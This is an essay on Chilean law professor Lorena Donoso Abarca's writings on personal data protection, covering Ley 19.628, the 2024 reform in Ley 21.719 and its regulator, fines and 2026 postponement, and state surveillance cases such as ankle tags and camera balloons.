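# Lorena Donoso Abarca on data protection and AI regulation in Chile

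## Lorena Donoso Abarca's career and her view of what data protection is for

Lorena Donoso Abarca is a Chilean lawyer who teaches at the Universidad de Chile and writes on personal data and information technology law. Her main subject, data protection, is the body of rules on collecting, storing, analysing and passing on information about people. Chile's general data protection statute, Ley 19.628, dates from 1999, and Congress rewrote it in 2024 with Ley 21.719. Donoso's two works on the subject came out in 2021 and 2022, while the reform was still a bill.

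Donoso studied law at the Universidad de Chile and took a master's degree in informatics and law at the Universidad Complutense in Madrid. She founded and directed the Universidad de Chile's Centro de Estudios en Derecho Informático, a centre for computer law. According to her author notes from 2021 and 2022, she also arbitrates disputes over internet domain names for NIC Chile, which registers addresses ending in .cl, and sits on the council of the Instituto Chileno de Derecho y Tecnologías. Her professorship is in procedural law, the law of how courts work. The university's *Cuenta Pública Departamentos, Centros e Instituto 2020* lists her in that department as an associate professor in the teaching category, with 12 hours compared with 44 for full-time colleagues, and as an elected member of the department's council. She taught a course on electronic evidence and signatures and ran a thesis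 workshop on investigative measures under the Budapest Convention, the treaty on cybercrime. She is not among the four people named on the university's *Academics*, an undated staff page for law and technology.

Donoso wrote both works with Carlos Reusser Monsálvez, who teaches information law at the Universidad Alberto Hurtado, so the positions in them are joint. *Protección de Datos Personales* (Donoso Abarca and Reusser Monsálvez, 2021) sets out the subject for the Academia Judicial, which trains Chile's judges, and is number 32 in its series of teaching materials. *La protección de los datos personales en Chile* (Donoso Abarca and Reusser Monsálvez, 2022) is a 224-page book with nearly the same summary. Because they were writing for judges, Donoso and Reusser worked from real disputes, Chilean and foreign, and gave their opinion on whether the courts had applied the rules correctly. They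 also warned that lawyers will often need help from scientists to understand the facts. *El nuevo sistema de protección de los datos personales* (Riveros Ferrada, Aldunate Lizana and colleagues, 2026), number 90 in the same series, covers the new law.

### The basic terms

Ley 19.628 defines personal data as any information about an identified or identifiable natural person. This includes photographs, voice recordings and biological samples, but not facts about companies, because the protection rests on human dignity. It can be difficult to decide who is "identifiable". The description "the man with brown hair" does not identify anyone among millions of people. On an early reading, Convention 108, the Council of Europe's 1981 treaty on automated data processing, covered only people who could be identified easily, which left out fingerprints and DNA. The European Union's General Data Protection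 Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in 2018, is much broader and covers anyone who can be singled out, directly or indirectly, by a name, a location, an online identifier or a genetic trait.

Processing means any operation on personal data, by computer or by hand, from collection to deletion. Papers kept in no order fall outside the rules because nobody could find particular data in them. To illustrate the roles, Donoso Abarca and Reusser Monsálvez imagine a journalism student, Santiago Sepúlveda, on whom the Universidad de Chile keeps records. Sepúlveda is the data subject, and the university is the controller because it decides why and how to use the records. A technology firm that handles the records under contract does so on the university's behalf.

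Access, rectification and erasure are three of the four classic rights that a data subject has against a controller. Access means finding out what data the controller holds. Rectification means having wrong or incomplete data corrected free of charge, and the controller must pass the correction on to everyone who received the data. Erasure applies to data that are unnecessary or excessive, or that the controller holds without consent or a legal basis. A customer who has taken store credit, for example, cannot make the shop delete the file while the contract is running. A controller who notices that it has no basis for keeping data must delete them without waiting for a request.

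Objection is a demand to stop processing data because of something particular in the person's situation. The authors give the example of someone whom a commercial bulletin lists as a debtor on a promissory note while a court is still deciding whether the note is forged. That person can object, and the bulletin can then block the entry, suspending all use of it until the final judgment. The bulletin should not delete the entry, since reporting unpaid notes is its legal job. The 1999 statute itself mentions objection only for advertising, market research and opinion polls, in wording the authors call ambiguous.

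### Refusals with nobody to ask

The training text begins by describing how, until the early 1980s, people in countries with codified legal systems like Chile's kept being refused things for no apparent reason. Banks turned down loans, insurers would not offer health cover, landlords and schools said no, and employers passed over people who were plainly competent. In each case, somebody had gathered data from many sources, analysed them, and drawn a conclusion about the person. That person could not find out who had decided or on what information, and had nobody to ask for an explanation. On this account, data protection exists to bring such decisions back under the rule of law.

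Donoso Abarca and Reusser Monsálvez tell this as general history, without citing particular refusals, but their Chilean material is more concrete. They write that for years hardly anyone in Chile made a decision about a person without consulting Dicom, a credit information company whose report could settle a job application or a tenancy. They also reproduce a November 2020 Supreme Court ruling against the state-owned BancoEstado. A woman had paid off a debt in July 2018. The bank knew this but kept the written-off debt in its internal records and used it to refuse her access to finance. The court found that the bank had acted arbitrarily and illegally, violating the constitutional guarantees of equality before the law and property.

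That choice of guarantees comes close to demonstrating Donoso and Reusser's main thesis, that data protection serves all fundamental rights. The harm was to her ability to borrow on the same terms as other people, and a law that protected only secrecy would have done little for her, since nobody had exposed a secret of hers. Their favourite example is trade union membership. Joining a union is a collective and fairly public act, yet a list of members in the wrong hands can keep people out of work. So they measure the sensitivity of data by the risk of arbitrary discrimination. They add that no personal data are trivial, since even the smallest detail can be combined with others into a profile detailed enough for someone to steer the person's choices as a consumer or voter.

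### Why the authors reject "privacy"

Donoso Abarca and Reusser Monsálvez spend much of their first chapter arguing that "privacy" is a poor name for the remedy if the harm is discrimination based on hidden files. They trace the American idea of privacy to an 1890 article by Samuel Warren and Louis Brandeis, which responded to intrusive newspapers and their cameras with a "right to be let alone". Warren and Brandeis based that right on property, by analogy with an author's right not to publish a manuscript. American judges have since extended it case by case to cover the home, silence about one's political opinions, pornography kept in the house, illegally obtained evidence and much else. Donoso Abarca and Reusser Monsálvez conclude that nobody can identify its core.

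They also think the word "privacy" arrived in Chile by accident. Spanish-language websites copied the "privacy policy" of American ones, and the term spread although, in their view, it has no content in Chilean legal doctrine. The American concept also affected institutions. During Sebastián Piñera's first presidency (2010–2014), US Department of Commerce officials visited Chile's consumer agency to explain their understanding of data protection. The authors connect those visits to a bill that would have made the agency one of the country's data protection authorities.

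Rodolfo Figueroa García-Huidobro disagrees. His 2014 book *Privacidad* draws on American law to argue that privacy is already a fundamental right in Chile, covering certain bodies, objects and spaces. The authors call the attempt exotic and reply that the concept is in neither the Constitution nor the statutes. This is the weaker part of their case, because their own preferred right was not written in the German constitution either; judges derived it. They note elsewhere that European courts created the right to an unpolluted environment in the same way. Their better argument is that a right built around seclusion does not explain what is wrong with a blacklist of union members.

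European lawyers first tried "intimacy" (*intimidad*), which failed the same test because it concerns a person's inner thoughts and has little to do with records in circulation. In 1993 Spain's Constitutional Court accepted that intimacy alone did not protect people enough against new technology. The authors favour a solution that came from Germany. In 1982 the German parliament unanimously passed a census law, with little debate, that obliged people to answer more than a hundred questions, and some refused. Germany's Constitutional Court struck down parts of the law in 1983. It based a right of informational self-determination on human dignity and the free development of personality. Under this right, individuals decide, in principle, who may disclose and use data about them.

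The court argued that people who cannot tell what others know about them lose some of their freedom to plan and decide. Someone who expects the authorities to record attendance at a political meeting will probably stay at home. This harms both the individual and democracy, which depends on people taking part. The judges allowed the state to limit the right in the general interest if a clear law provides for it, the limit is proportionate, and there are safeguards in how the data are handled.

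Donoso and Reusser base their definition on this. They describe a person's right to control the obtaining, holding, processing and transmission of data about them, and to set the conditions. The right applies whether or not the data are intimate. One could object that control over *any* information about oneself is at least as boundless as American privacy. They could answer that the right applies to operations that can be listed, each of which carries duties for an identifiable controller. That makes the right easier for a judge to apply, though hard conflicts with other people's rights must still be argued case by case.

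### The constitutional amendment of 2018

Chile reached this position late. For most of two decades its courts had to base data protection on the constitutional right to private life. In 2011 the Constitutional Court said that Ley 19.628 safeguards informational self-determination, but the statute's title still described it as a law on the protection of private life, which the authors consider a mistake. Ley 21.096, in force since 16 June 2018, ended that dependence by adding "the protection of their personal data" to the guarantees in article 19 No. 4 of the Constitution, beside private life and honour.

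The amendment that senators proposed in 2014 named rectification, completion, erasure and objection in the Constitution, and allowed processing only under a law or with the person's express consent. The final clause instead leaves the form and conditions to ordinary legislation. Donoso Abarca and Reusser Monsálvez nonetheless read it as requiring a good deal of the state. They argue that good principles in a statute are not enough without an independent authority and penalties that deter. Chile had no such authority when they wrote, but Ley 21.719 creates one.

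Supporters also expected the amendment to let people protect their personal data through the *recurso de protección*, a fast constitutional action against arbitrary or illegal acts. At first it changed little. In March 2019 the Supreme Court upheld a decision not to admit such an action, on the ground that it was the wrong route for protecting personal data. According to the paper, the trend turned from 2020, and it lists five rulings. In one, the court held that it was illegal to broadcast live from a man's home without his consent. In another, it held that it was illegal to circulate a person's image with the unfounded label "sexual harassment". In a third, it ruled against the public health insurer for punishing a doctor who had withheld patients' clinical records.

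### The right to be forgotten

The right of erasure has caused more trouble in the courts than the other rights, mostly under the name "right to be forgotten". Donoso Abarca and Reusser Monsálvez treat the right to be forgotten as the right of erasure applied to the internet. That classification matters a good deal in Chile because Ley 19.628 includes a right of erasure but does not mention a right to be forgotten.

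Their history of the phrase supports them. In December 2009, Europe's data protection authorities issued an opinion on the future of privacy that still did not mention it. In June 2010, Viviane Reding, a European commissioner, told a business audience that internet users should be able to correct or delete what they had put online, and she conflated this with moving their data between platforms. That November, the European Commission described it as people's right to have their data deleted once it is no longer needed for a legitimate purpose, which was hard to distinguish from erasure.

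The test case concerned two notices that the Spanish newspaper *La Vanguardia* printed in 1998 for the auction of property seized from a lawyer, Mario Costeja González, over social security debts. In November 2009 he searched for his name on Google and found the notices, though he had settled the matter years earlier. The newspaper refused to remove them, arguing that the facts were true, a ministry had ordered the notices, and the right to inform was at stake. Google's Spanish subsidiary replied that it only sold advertising and referred him to the parent company in California. In July 2010 the Spanish data protection agency decided that the newspaper could keep its pages, since it had published them on a public authority's orders, but that Google had to remove the data from its index. This was because running a search engine is itself data processing, and whoever does it answers to data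 subjects like any other controller.

Google went to court, and the Spanish judges asked the Court of Justice of the European Union whether European law covered a search engine run from abroad, whether indexing was processing, and whether erasure applied to search engines. In May 2014 the court ruled in Costeja's favour on all three points. It did so by interpreting a 1995 directive that contains no right to be forgotten, which is good evidence that the old right was enough. The authors point out that this directive is in practice the model for Chile's 1999 law. They also say Chilean judges have reason to read their own statute in light of European law, because Chile's association agreement with the European Community promises data protection compatible with the highest international standards.

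The authors cite three Chilean Supreme Court cases, with docket numbers from 2017 and 2018, as examples of a persistent refusal to recognise a right to have personal data deleted from digital platforms. If the right to be forgotten is just a right to erasure, those rulings denied claimants a right the statute already gave them. In a fourth case the court agreed to hear the claim, but the claimant withdrew it. Five rulings since 2020 have been more favourable, but as the authors summarise them, none concerns an accurate old report that its subject wants removed from a search engine.

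Those are the cases where *La Vanguardia*'s objection has force. The Spanish agency's compromise leaves the article online, but most readers would only have found it through a search, so delisting does restrict what the public learns. The European court allowed for this by making an exception where the public has a strong interest in the information, for instance because of the person's role in public life. Erasure, as the authors define it, depends on whether the data are still necessary and whether there is a legal basis for keeping them. That is easy to answer for a paid debt in a bank's files, but for a true news story somebody has to decide how long the public will need it. Classing the claim as erasure allows Costeja's Chilean counterpart to bring it to court, but doesn't settle how the judge should rule.

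## Replacing Chile's 1999 data protection law

Ley 19.628 gave Chileans rights over their data in 1999 but created no agency to enforce them. Someone whose bank ignored a request for erasure had to sue before a civil judge in the bank's home district. In their text for the Academia Judicial, Donoso and Reusser write that few people did, although abuses happened every day. They cite no figures, but the burden of proof made a lawsuit unattractive. The claimant had to supply all the evidence, and most of it was in the defendant's computer systems, which the claimant had never seen.

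Even people who won in court gained little. Article 16 let the judge add a fine, so the authors overstate slightly when they write that the statute had no penalties. But the maximum fine was 50 UTM, an inflation-linked unit Chile uses to set fines, or about US$3,600 today. Compensation required proof of an actual loss. For most companies, the main consequence of breaking the law was damage to their reputation.

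The rewritten statute was due to take effect on 1 December 2026. Two weeks before that date, Congress passed a bill to postpone it until 15 October 2027 (Zecchetto, 2026, *Congreso despacha proyecto que posterga la entrada en vigencia de la ley*).

### The dispute over the regulator

Donoso and Reusser wanted a specialised authority like those of Italy, France and Spain. Officials at such an authority inform the public, inspect data controllers and fine them. Anyone can complain to it without hiring a lawyer, and anyone who disagrees with its decision can go to the ordinary courts. They insist that the authority must have technical expertise and must not answer to the government, because the state is one of the largest holders of personal data in the country and the authority would otherwise have to supervise its own superiors.

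Congress merged a bill from President Michelle Bachelet's government with one from a group of senators, and at first approved a specialised authority. The executive then amended the text to give the job to the Transparency Council, which oversees access to public information. Donoso Abarca and Reusser Monsálvez attribute the change to intense lobbying by the Council. They objected that political parties divide the Council's seats among themselves, a practice Chileans call *cuoteo*, and that people chosen this way would interpret the law, investigate companies, decide complaints about fundamental rights and impose fines.

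There is still a decent case for the Council. It already had staff and a budget, and under the access-to-information law, Ley 20.285, it was responsible for monitoring how public bodies handled personal data. Requests for government documents often conflict with protecting the personal data in them, and a single body could resolve that conflict. However, an institution whose main job is to release documents may be poor at protecting the people described in them, and the Council would have had to learn to supervise private companies.

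Congress eventually went back to the idea of a separate body. *Ley Núm. 21.719* (2024), published in the Diario Oficial, creates the Agencia de Protección de Datos Personales as an autonomous, technical public corporation. Because their fields overlap, the Agency and the Transparency Council must each request the other's opinion before issuing general rules that affect the other's field. The body consulted has thirty days to reply, and the body making the rule must address the opinion in its reasons but need not follow it.

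The new law creates the separate authority the authors wanted, but their objection to *cuoteo* applies to it too. The President nominates the Agency's councillors and two thirds of the Senate must agree, which is also how Ley 20.285 fills the Transparency Council. A government rarely holds two thirds of the Senate, so it has to bargain with the opposition over names. The new law sets stricter requirements for councillors, who must have a recognised reputation in data protection, work full time apart from some teaching, and leave after a single six-year term. As on the Transparency Council, they cannot hold a leadership post in a party, and only the Supreme Court can remove them. The Agency deals with the President through the Ministry of Economy, which must also process the approval of its statutes, and Congress sets most of its funding each year. These arrangements give the Agency some independence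 from the government, but less than the authors' description of an ideal authority suggests.

### What changes for someone with a complaint

Under the new law, for example, a bank customer who wants a paid debt erased from the bank's internal files writes to the bank, which has thirty days to answer and can extend that once by another thirty. Meanwhile, the customer can ask the bank to block the data temporarily. The bank must answer that request within two working days and cannot use the data until it does. If the bank refuses erasure or doesn't respond, the customer has thirty working days to complain to the Agency, on paper or online. The Agency can demand documents from the bank and has up to six months to decide. Either side can then challenge the decision in a court of appeals.

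The rules on proof address the authors' criticism most directly. A controller must be able to prove that it had consent or another legal basis for using the data. After a security incident, it must also prove that it had protective measures and that they were working, so the customer no longer has to work out what happened inside the controller's computers.

The new procedure is a good way to get a file corrected, but compensation is still slow. Article 47 covers both financial and other harm, but the customer can claim compensation only once the Agency's decision in their favour is final, including any appeal. The customer must then go to a civil court and show that the infringement caused harm.

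Two other changes bear on the authors' older complaints. Congress renamed the statute to refer to the protection of personal data instead of "private life", although article 30 still includes protecting private life in the Agency's purpose. The law also covers foreign companies that offer goods or services to people in Chile or monitor their behaviour, so a Chilean with Mario Costeja's problem could complain in Chile about a search engine run from California. It is less clear whether the complaint would succeed, because article 7 rules out erasure where the processing is necessary for freedom of opinion and information. That exception protects a newspaper's archive, but the Agency and the courts will have to decide whether it also protects a search index.

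### Portability and its price

Ley 19.628 did not include a right to portability, which lets people take a copy of the data they have given to one controller, in a format that other systems can read, and pass it to another. The January 2021 draft allowed controllers to charge their direct costs for this right and no other. Donoso and Reusser found that strange. They argued that portability is one expression of a constitutional right, and that the draft would have made it available only to those who could pay.

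Congress largely fixed this. Under article 10, controllers can charge direct costs only when someone uses the right of access or portability more than once in a quarter, so most people will never pay. The Agency will set the method for calculating those costs. But the law kept the draft's limit on portability, which covers only data that a controller processes automatically on the basis of consent. The European rules, as the authors quote them, also cover data processed to carry out a contract. A Chilean bank that keeps a customer's payment history because the loan contract requires it could refuse to provide a portable copy, leaving the customer to rely on the ordinary right of access.

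### Making companies admit to breaches

Academics had argued for years that controllers should have to tell people about lost or stolen data, so that those people could limit the damage. Donoso and Reusser point out, however, that a company has no natural incentive to announce a failure for which it will probably be liable. The draft therefore made deliberately failing to report these breaches a very serious infringement, with a fine of 5,001 to 10,000 UTM.

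Ley 21.719 keeps that approach and doubles the maximum. The controller must report a breach to the Agency "without undue delay" if there is a reasonable risk to people's rights. It must also tell the people affected if the breach involves sensitive data, financial data or data about children under 14. If it cannot reach each of them, it must publish a notice in a national news outlet. Failing to report without intent is a serious infringement, one grade below a deliberate omission. The law also treats reporting oneself to the Agency as a mitigating circumstance.

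Whether this is enough depends on how often the Agency catches companies that hide breaches. Suppose a company knows that its security was inadequate, a serious infringement with a maximum fine of 10,000 UTM. If it reports the breach, it risks that fine, probably reduced. If it hides the breach and the Agency finds out, it risks the same fine plus up to 20,000 UTM for the concealment, assuming the Agency treats the two as separate acts. At those maximums, a company that cared only about fines would stay silent if it thought the chance of discovery was below one in three. The reduction for self-reporting lowers that threshold, but if the Agency had few inspectors, many companies would still put their chance of discovery below it.

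### The fines

The draft that Donoso and Reusser described already set much higher maximum fines than the 1999 statute. Congress then raised them again, most of all for minor infringements, where the maximum is now fifty times the draft's. The last column converts the fines to pesos using the UTM value of 72,440 pesos that *Diario Financiero* listed in mid-November 2026.

| Infringement | Draft, January 2021 | Ley 21.719 | Maximum in pesos |
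|---|---|---|---|
| Minor, such as having no working contact address | Warning or 1–100 UTM | Warning or up to 5,000 UTM | 362 million |
| Serious, such as using data without a legal basis | 101–5,000 UTM | Up to 10,000 UTM | 724 million |
| Very serious, such as knowingly passing on false data | 5,001–10,000 UTM | Up to 20,000 UTM | 1,449 million |

The highest ordinary fine is therefore about US$1.5 million. Congress also dropped the minimums, so the Agency could impose a small fine even for a very serious infringement. It has to weigh the harm done, the number of people affected, the profit made and the offender's ability to pay.

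The Agency can fine repeat offenders up to three times the normal amount. If a company is too large to count legally as a small or medium business, the Agency can instead fine it up to 2% of annual revenue for serious infringements and 4% for very serious ones, if that is more than the tripled amount. The 4% limit exceeds the tripled maximum only for companies with annual revenue above roughly US$109 million. The Agency can also apply it only to companies with at least two sanctions in the previous thirty months, whereas European regulators can apply their 4% limit to a first offence. A large retailer or bank could therefore treat its first fine as a tolerable expense. Such a company may worry more about the law's public register of sanctions, which shows each entry for five years.

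The authors also thought that the power to suspend a company's data processing for thirty days, renewable indefinitely, would paralyse the company or drive it into insolvency. In the final text, suspension is a sanction for repeated very serious infringements within two years. It does not affect stored data, and the Agency cannot order it where it would harm the data subjects. The Agency can still renew the order for as long as the company disobeys.

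### Her advice to doctors

Donoso returned to the new law on her own in *Protección de Datos Sector de la Salud* (Donoso Abarca, 2025), slides for the Colegio Médico, Chile's medical association. Some of them bear a date in November 2025 and others April 2026, when she counted eight months left to prepare. Many paraphrase the statute. The slide on protection by design, for example, repeats article 14 quáter almost word for word: controllers must build safeguards in before they start processing, taking account of cost, technology and risk, and by default use only the data that a task strictly needs. It would be a mistake to read such slides as her opinions. (One slide does call the idea *privacidad por diseño*, using the word that she and Reusser had spent a chapter rejecting.)

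Her practical advice shows her own emphasis more clearly. Under the heading "demonstrable responsibility" she tells health providers to adopt technical safeguards, keep internal policies up to date, train staff and respond quickly to incidents. Elsewhere she also recommends an inventory of personal data, a record of every processing activity, a supervisory committee and periodic audits. The law now puts the burden of proof on the provider, so a clinic that protects its records well but documents nothing could still lose a case before the Agency.

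Donoso criticizes the definition of sensitive data, writing on a slide that the legislators meant to write a closed list, "pero no lo lograron totalmente" (but did not entirely manage it). She gives no reason, but the wording of article 2 suggests one. It begins with people's physical or moral characteristics and facts of their private life, then lists what such data must reveal, including ethnic origin, union membership, socioeconomic situation, health and sexual orientation. A record that a patient was adopted, for example, contains a fact of private life but need not reveal anything on the list. A strict reader would say the record is not sensitive, while a reader who gives weight to the opening words might say it is. Its classification determines whether a clinic must tell patients about a leak and how large a fine it risks.

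On the same slide she describes sensitive data as data whose use could lead to arbitrary discrimination. She and Reusser proposed this test in 2021, and article 2 does not contain it. Under the test, the adoption case would depend on whether anyone is likely to treat the patient worse because of the record, which is a more useful question than whether adoption resembles the items on a list. But a clinic would find it harder to know in advance which records need the stricter treatment.

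Another slide, after the procedure for security incidents, contains only "72HRS". Seventy-two hours is the GDPR's normal deadline for reporting a breach to the regulator. Chile's article 14 sexies doesn't specify a number of hours, so doctors should not read the slide as stating what that article requires.

Overall, she presents the law as fundamental progress and the Agency as an authority that meets international standards. She expects people to find it easier to enforce their rights through what she calls an administrative habeas data, a complaint to the Agency instead of a lawsuit. But she also says that only the Agency can issue the instructions public bodies and private institutions need to apply the law, and that other regulations must change to match it. Under her timetable, the first councillors were to take office in May 2026, and small and medium businesses would face only warnings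 during the first year.

### The postponement of 2026

The councillors were not in place on time. In February, The Standard CIO's trade article *2026 y la proteccion de datos* (2026) reported that another law, Ley 21.806, would bring the installation of the Agency's council forward to June. By late August the government was considering a one-year delay. Cooperativa's *Expresidente del CPLT criticó eventual postergación de un año* (2026) reported that Marcelo Drago, a former head of the Transparency Council who now leads an association of data protection professionals, said in a radio interview that any delay should last at most six months and serve only to get the Agency installed.

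On 31 August, the President sent the Senate a bill to postpone the new law's start to 1 December 2027. The bill also adjusted the penalties for the first year, according to Guerrero's *Nueva Ley de Protección de Datos* (2026), a law firm's briefing, but left the substantive duties unchanged. According to the Senate's *Protección de datos personales* (2026), the bill was proposed because companies and public bodies needed more time to adapt and the Agency needed time to issue its rules. Felipe Harboe, a former senator who had co-sponsored the original reform, asked the Senate's constitution committee to phase the law in and keep its substantive rules in force.

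In late October the full Senate voted 33 to 6 for a shorter delay, to 15 October 2027, according to CNN Chile's *Avanza en el Senado proyecto que posterga hasta octubre de 2027* (2026). The Chamber of Deputies approved the postponement in mid-November. El Mostrador's *Cámara aprueba postergar Ley de Protección de Datos Personales* (2026), published on 19 November, reported that the bill was ready to become law and provided for the early appointment of the councillors. Only the formalities of promulgation by the President and publication in the official gazette remained, but they mattered because the old date was twelve days away.

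The government's reason has some force, because companies cannot comply with instructions that nobody has written, and Donoso had told the doctors in April that the Agency still had to write them. But the state had two years to set up the Agency, and 24 Horas' *La ley se posterga, pero los riesgos siguen* (2026) gives its absence as one cause of the delay. During the extra ten and a half months, data subjects would still have to take their complaints to a civil judge. Harboe's proposal would have spared them part of the delay's effects, since a company can stop using data it has no legal basis to use whether or not a regulator exists. A column in El Mostrador's *Ley de Datos Personales* (2026) argues that the extra time makes sense only if the government uses it to appoint the council, install the Agency and publish the guidance.

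The bill also enlarges the Agency's council from three members to five. For the first appointments, the President will propose all five members together, two for six years, two for four and one for two. The Senate must again agree by two thirds. Staggered terms should stop any one government from replacing the whole council at once. But parties can divide five seats among themselves more easily than they can share a single vacancy, and Donoso and Reusser hoped to avoid that kind of bargain when they argued against the Transparency Council.

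## How the state may use personal data

Until the new law takes effect, Chile's public bodies process personal data under Ley 19.628 of 1999, which has never required them to ask people's permission. A public body may process personal data as long as it acts within its powers and follows the statute. The Ministry of Education can keep files on pupils, and the prison service can keep files on prisoners, because other laws give them duties that require those files.

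Donoso Abarca and Reusser Monsálvez read this as exempting a public body only from the need for consent. The body must still tell people it is using their data, keep the data accurate and secure, use them only for the purpose for which it collected them, and hold them for a limited time. If the body ignores a court order in a habeas data case, the court can suspend the body's head for five to fifteen days. The body also owes compensation for financial and moral harm if it processes data improperly.

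### Where a public body's powers end

Because the state doesn't need consent, how it may use personal data depends largely on each body's powers. The authors' clearest example is a doctor who withheld patients' clinical records from Fonasa, the public health insurer. In 2020 the Supreme Court accepted that Fonasa could audit the scheme under which its members choose their own doctor, but held that this did not entitle it to request and read the records. Doing so would violate article 19 No. 4 of the Constitution.

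This limit is useful because otherwise a body with a legitimate task could demand anything that might help with it. The authors do not discuss that the limit also makes it harder to catch a doctor who bills for consultations that never happened. Fonasa could ask patients whether they attended, which reveals far less than the records, but their answers would not show whether a treatment was necessary.

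Donoso and Reusser's other Chilean example leads them to favour more disclosure. Some years earlier, the government had published the names of people who won grants for postgraduate study. They agree that the public should know who won and why, but argue that the state should then also publish how long each person held the grant, whether they finished the degree, and whether they met conditions such as working for the government afterwards. This would protect graduates whom readers might suspect of taking public money for nothing. But it would be hard on someone who dropped out because of illness, unless the entry also gave the reason, which is even more private.

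The authors discuss the national intelligence agency less thoroughly. It can require any state service to hand over the information it thinks it needs. They say the agency must prevent leaks, improper access and use for other purposes. But its legal purpose is to produce intelligence from every field, so almost any use would fit.

### Electronic ankle tags

The authors consider criminal justice the most serious use of location tracking for fundamental rights, and they examine ankle tags at length. Ley 18.216 lets some convicted people serve their sentences outside prison. The authorities can use a tag to check that the wearer stays at home during set hours or keeps away from a particular person. The state is responsible for the data even if it hires a company to run the system.

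The authors class the data as sensitive because people around the wearer might use it to discriminate. They say a tag could reveal places, dates, behaviour, physical exertion and even rises in blood pressure. They do not name a Chilean device that measures blood pressure, so that example is best read as a warning about what the state might buy.

The authors ask why the state should monitor someone all day if a court has only ordered that person to stay at home from 21:00 to 7:00, and why a monitoring tag should record physical activity if the order is to keep away from someone. They think even location data can be more than the purpose requires, and that the state must then collect only the minimum.

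I find no good answer to the curfew question in the purpose of the sentence itself.

Under a night curfew, the authorities can justify a daytime signal that the tag's strap is intact, because the wearer could otherwise remove the tag unnoticed. That signal doesn't require a record of where the wearer went. Daytime tracks might help to solve crimes, but a court that imposes a night curfew has not ordered surveillance for that purpose. An order to keep away from someone applies all day, so the authorities do need the wearer's position at 15:00, but they don't need to record the wearer's pulse.

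The authors say the state should delete or anonymise the data once the wearer has served the sentence. Deletion is safer, because a track that begins at the same house every morning can identify whoever lives there, even without a name.

They also hold that the state needs a judge's authorisation to use tag data to open investigations into anyone other than the wearer. They compare tags to listening devices. The comparison explains the rule well, because police who could search the data freely would have a sensor inside a home that no judge had let them enter.

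Their proposal for the rest of the household is less convincing. Only the wearer is serving a sentence, so they argue that relatives have no duty to bear any burden, and that the state should obtain their express consent before processing information about them. The premise is right, but consent would work badly. A partner who refuses might send the wearer to prison, so few partners could refuse freely. If the wearer has been violent at home, the request would expose the partner to pressure from the person the court wants to control. Visitors would have to consent too. And under the new law people can withdraw consent at any time without giving a reason, so a family quarrel could disrupt a sentence halfway through.

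Keeping the household out of the data would be more practical. A curfew tag needs to report only whether the wearer is at home, and the authors' rules on minimum collection and judicial authorisation would deal with most of the remaining problems. Relatives should still know what the device records, especially if they are deciding whether to take the wearer in.

### The surveillance balloons

Two Santiago municipalities, Las Condes and Lo Barnechea, hired balloons carrying security cameras. In a 2015 case, someone requested an hour of the Las Condes footage under the access-to-information law. The Transparency Council unanimously refused because handing over such images is itself processing of personal data, some of it sensitive. Marcelo Drago, then a Council member, gave as another reason the difficulty of separating images of public places from images of private ones.

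The Supreme Court ruled on the balloons themselves on 1 June 2016. It recognised that they could violate private life and the inviolability of the home. People living within range might feel watched and controlled, it reasoned, and might change their habits or hold back from doing things in their own homes. It nevertheless allowed the filming on these conditions:

- The cameras may film public spaces. They may film open private spaces only while following a possible crime.
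- At least once a month, a municipal inspector or delegate must certify that the cameras have not captured private spaces such as homes, gardens or balconies.
- The municipality must destroy unnecessary recordings within 30 days.
- Every citizen has a right of access to the recordings, through a short procedure that the Court laid down.

Donoso Abarca and Reusser Monsálvez object that the Court built this system from nothing, using criteria foreign to the text of Ley 19.628. They do not say the conditions are bad, and most resemble principles they defend elsewhere. The Spanish video surveillance law they quote also sets a one-month limit for deleting footage.

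The authors can consistently make this objection and welcome the German judges' creation of informational self-determination, because those judges gave people a right and told the state that it needed a clear law to limit it. The Chilean Court found a threat to constitutional rights but then wrote the permission itself. A legislature could have asked whether the balloons were worth having at all, and could have given the monthly check to someone outside the municipality. But if the Court had dropped only the conditions, the cameras would have kept filming with fewer limits. The authors' argument therefore works better as a case for grounding the balloons until Congress acted, though they do not expressly demand that.

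Drago's point also makes the first condition doubtful, because an operator will struggle to separate public from private images while filming if officials struggle to do it afterwards.

### What Ley 21.719 changes

Under the new law, as published in the Diario Oficial, a public body still needs no consent to process personal data for its legal functions. It can pass data to another public body for a specific task within both bodies' powers. The recipient can use the data only for that task and must then delete or anonymise them, although it can keep them longer to handle complaints or carry out checks. Each body must also publish its data-sharing agreements on its website every month.

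People have fewer rights against the state than against a company. They can ask for access and correction, and they can object, but article 23 lets them request erasure only of data that one public body has received from another. A public body can also refuse a request that would hinder an inspection or investigation, and the person can then complain to the Agency.

When a public body breaks the rules, its head pays a fine of between 20% and 50% of a month's salary. If the body persists, the fine doubles and the head faces a five-day suspension. If the violation involves sensitive data, the fine is always 50%, with a suspension of up to thirty days. Fining the head is sensible because a fine on a ministry would only move money from one part of the state to another.

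The law affects each of the authors' cases differently. It may give Fonasa an argument, because article 16 bis allows processing of health data without consent for managing health systems, which arguably includes auditing doctors. But the 2020 ruling relied on the Constitution, which a statute cannot override.

Article 24, which bears on ankle tags, creates a special regime for sensitive data that public bodies use to prevent crime or carry out sentences. The basic principles still apply, including deletion when the purpose ends, which supports the authors' view on retention. But the article requires public bodies to share data for criminal investigations without mentioning a judge, though other laws may still require one. Because the regime covers only sensitive data, a literal reading would put a wearer's blood pressure under article 24 alone, while a plain location record would have the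 fuller protection of the ordinary rules. Classifying tag data as sensitive, as the authors did to obtain more protection, could therefore reduce protection under this article.

Another gap in the law affects the balloons. Article 15 ter requires an impact assessment, a study of the risks before processing starts, for any systematic monitoring of a publicly accessible area. But article 21, which lists the provisions that apply to public bodies, omits article 15 ter. A municipality could therefore argue that it need not assess its cameras, although a shopping centre would have to. The best reply is that article 1 applies the law to all processing by public bodies, but that reading would leave the list in article 21 with little purpose.

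These rules take effect with the rest of the statute in October 2027. Article 24 also lets the Agency issue instructions on police and sentencing data after hearing from the bodies concerned.

### Algorithms in government

Article 21 also omits article 8 bis, the general right to challenge automated decisions. Contreras Vásquez and Soto Maturana (2025), in *Transparencia algorítmica y sistema de decisiones automatizadas en salud*, conclude that the right does not apply to public bodies. That matters because the state already uses many automated decision systems. *Informe nacional de Chile*, by Arancibia Madriaga and González Espina, reports that a public list kept by GobLab, a laboratory at the Universidad Adolfo Ibáñez, grew from 50 systems in 2021 to 117. Contreras Vásquez and Soto Maturana give 127, citing the laboratory's March 2025 report. Both counts include systems that only advise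 an official.

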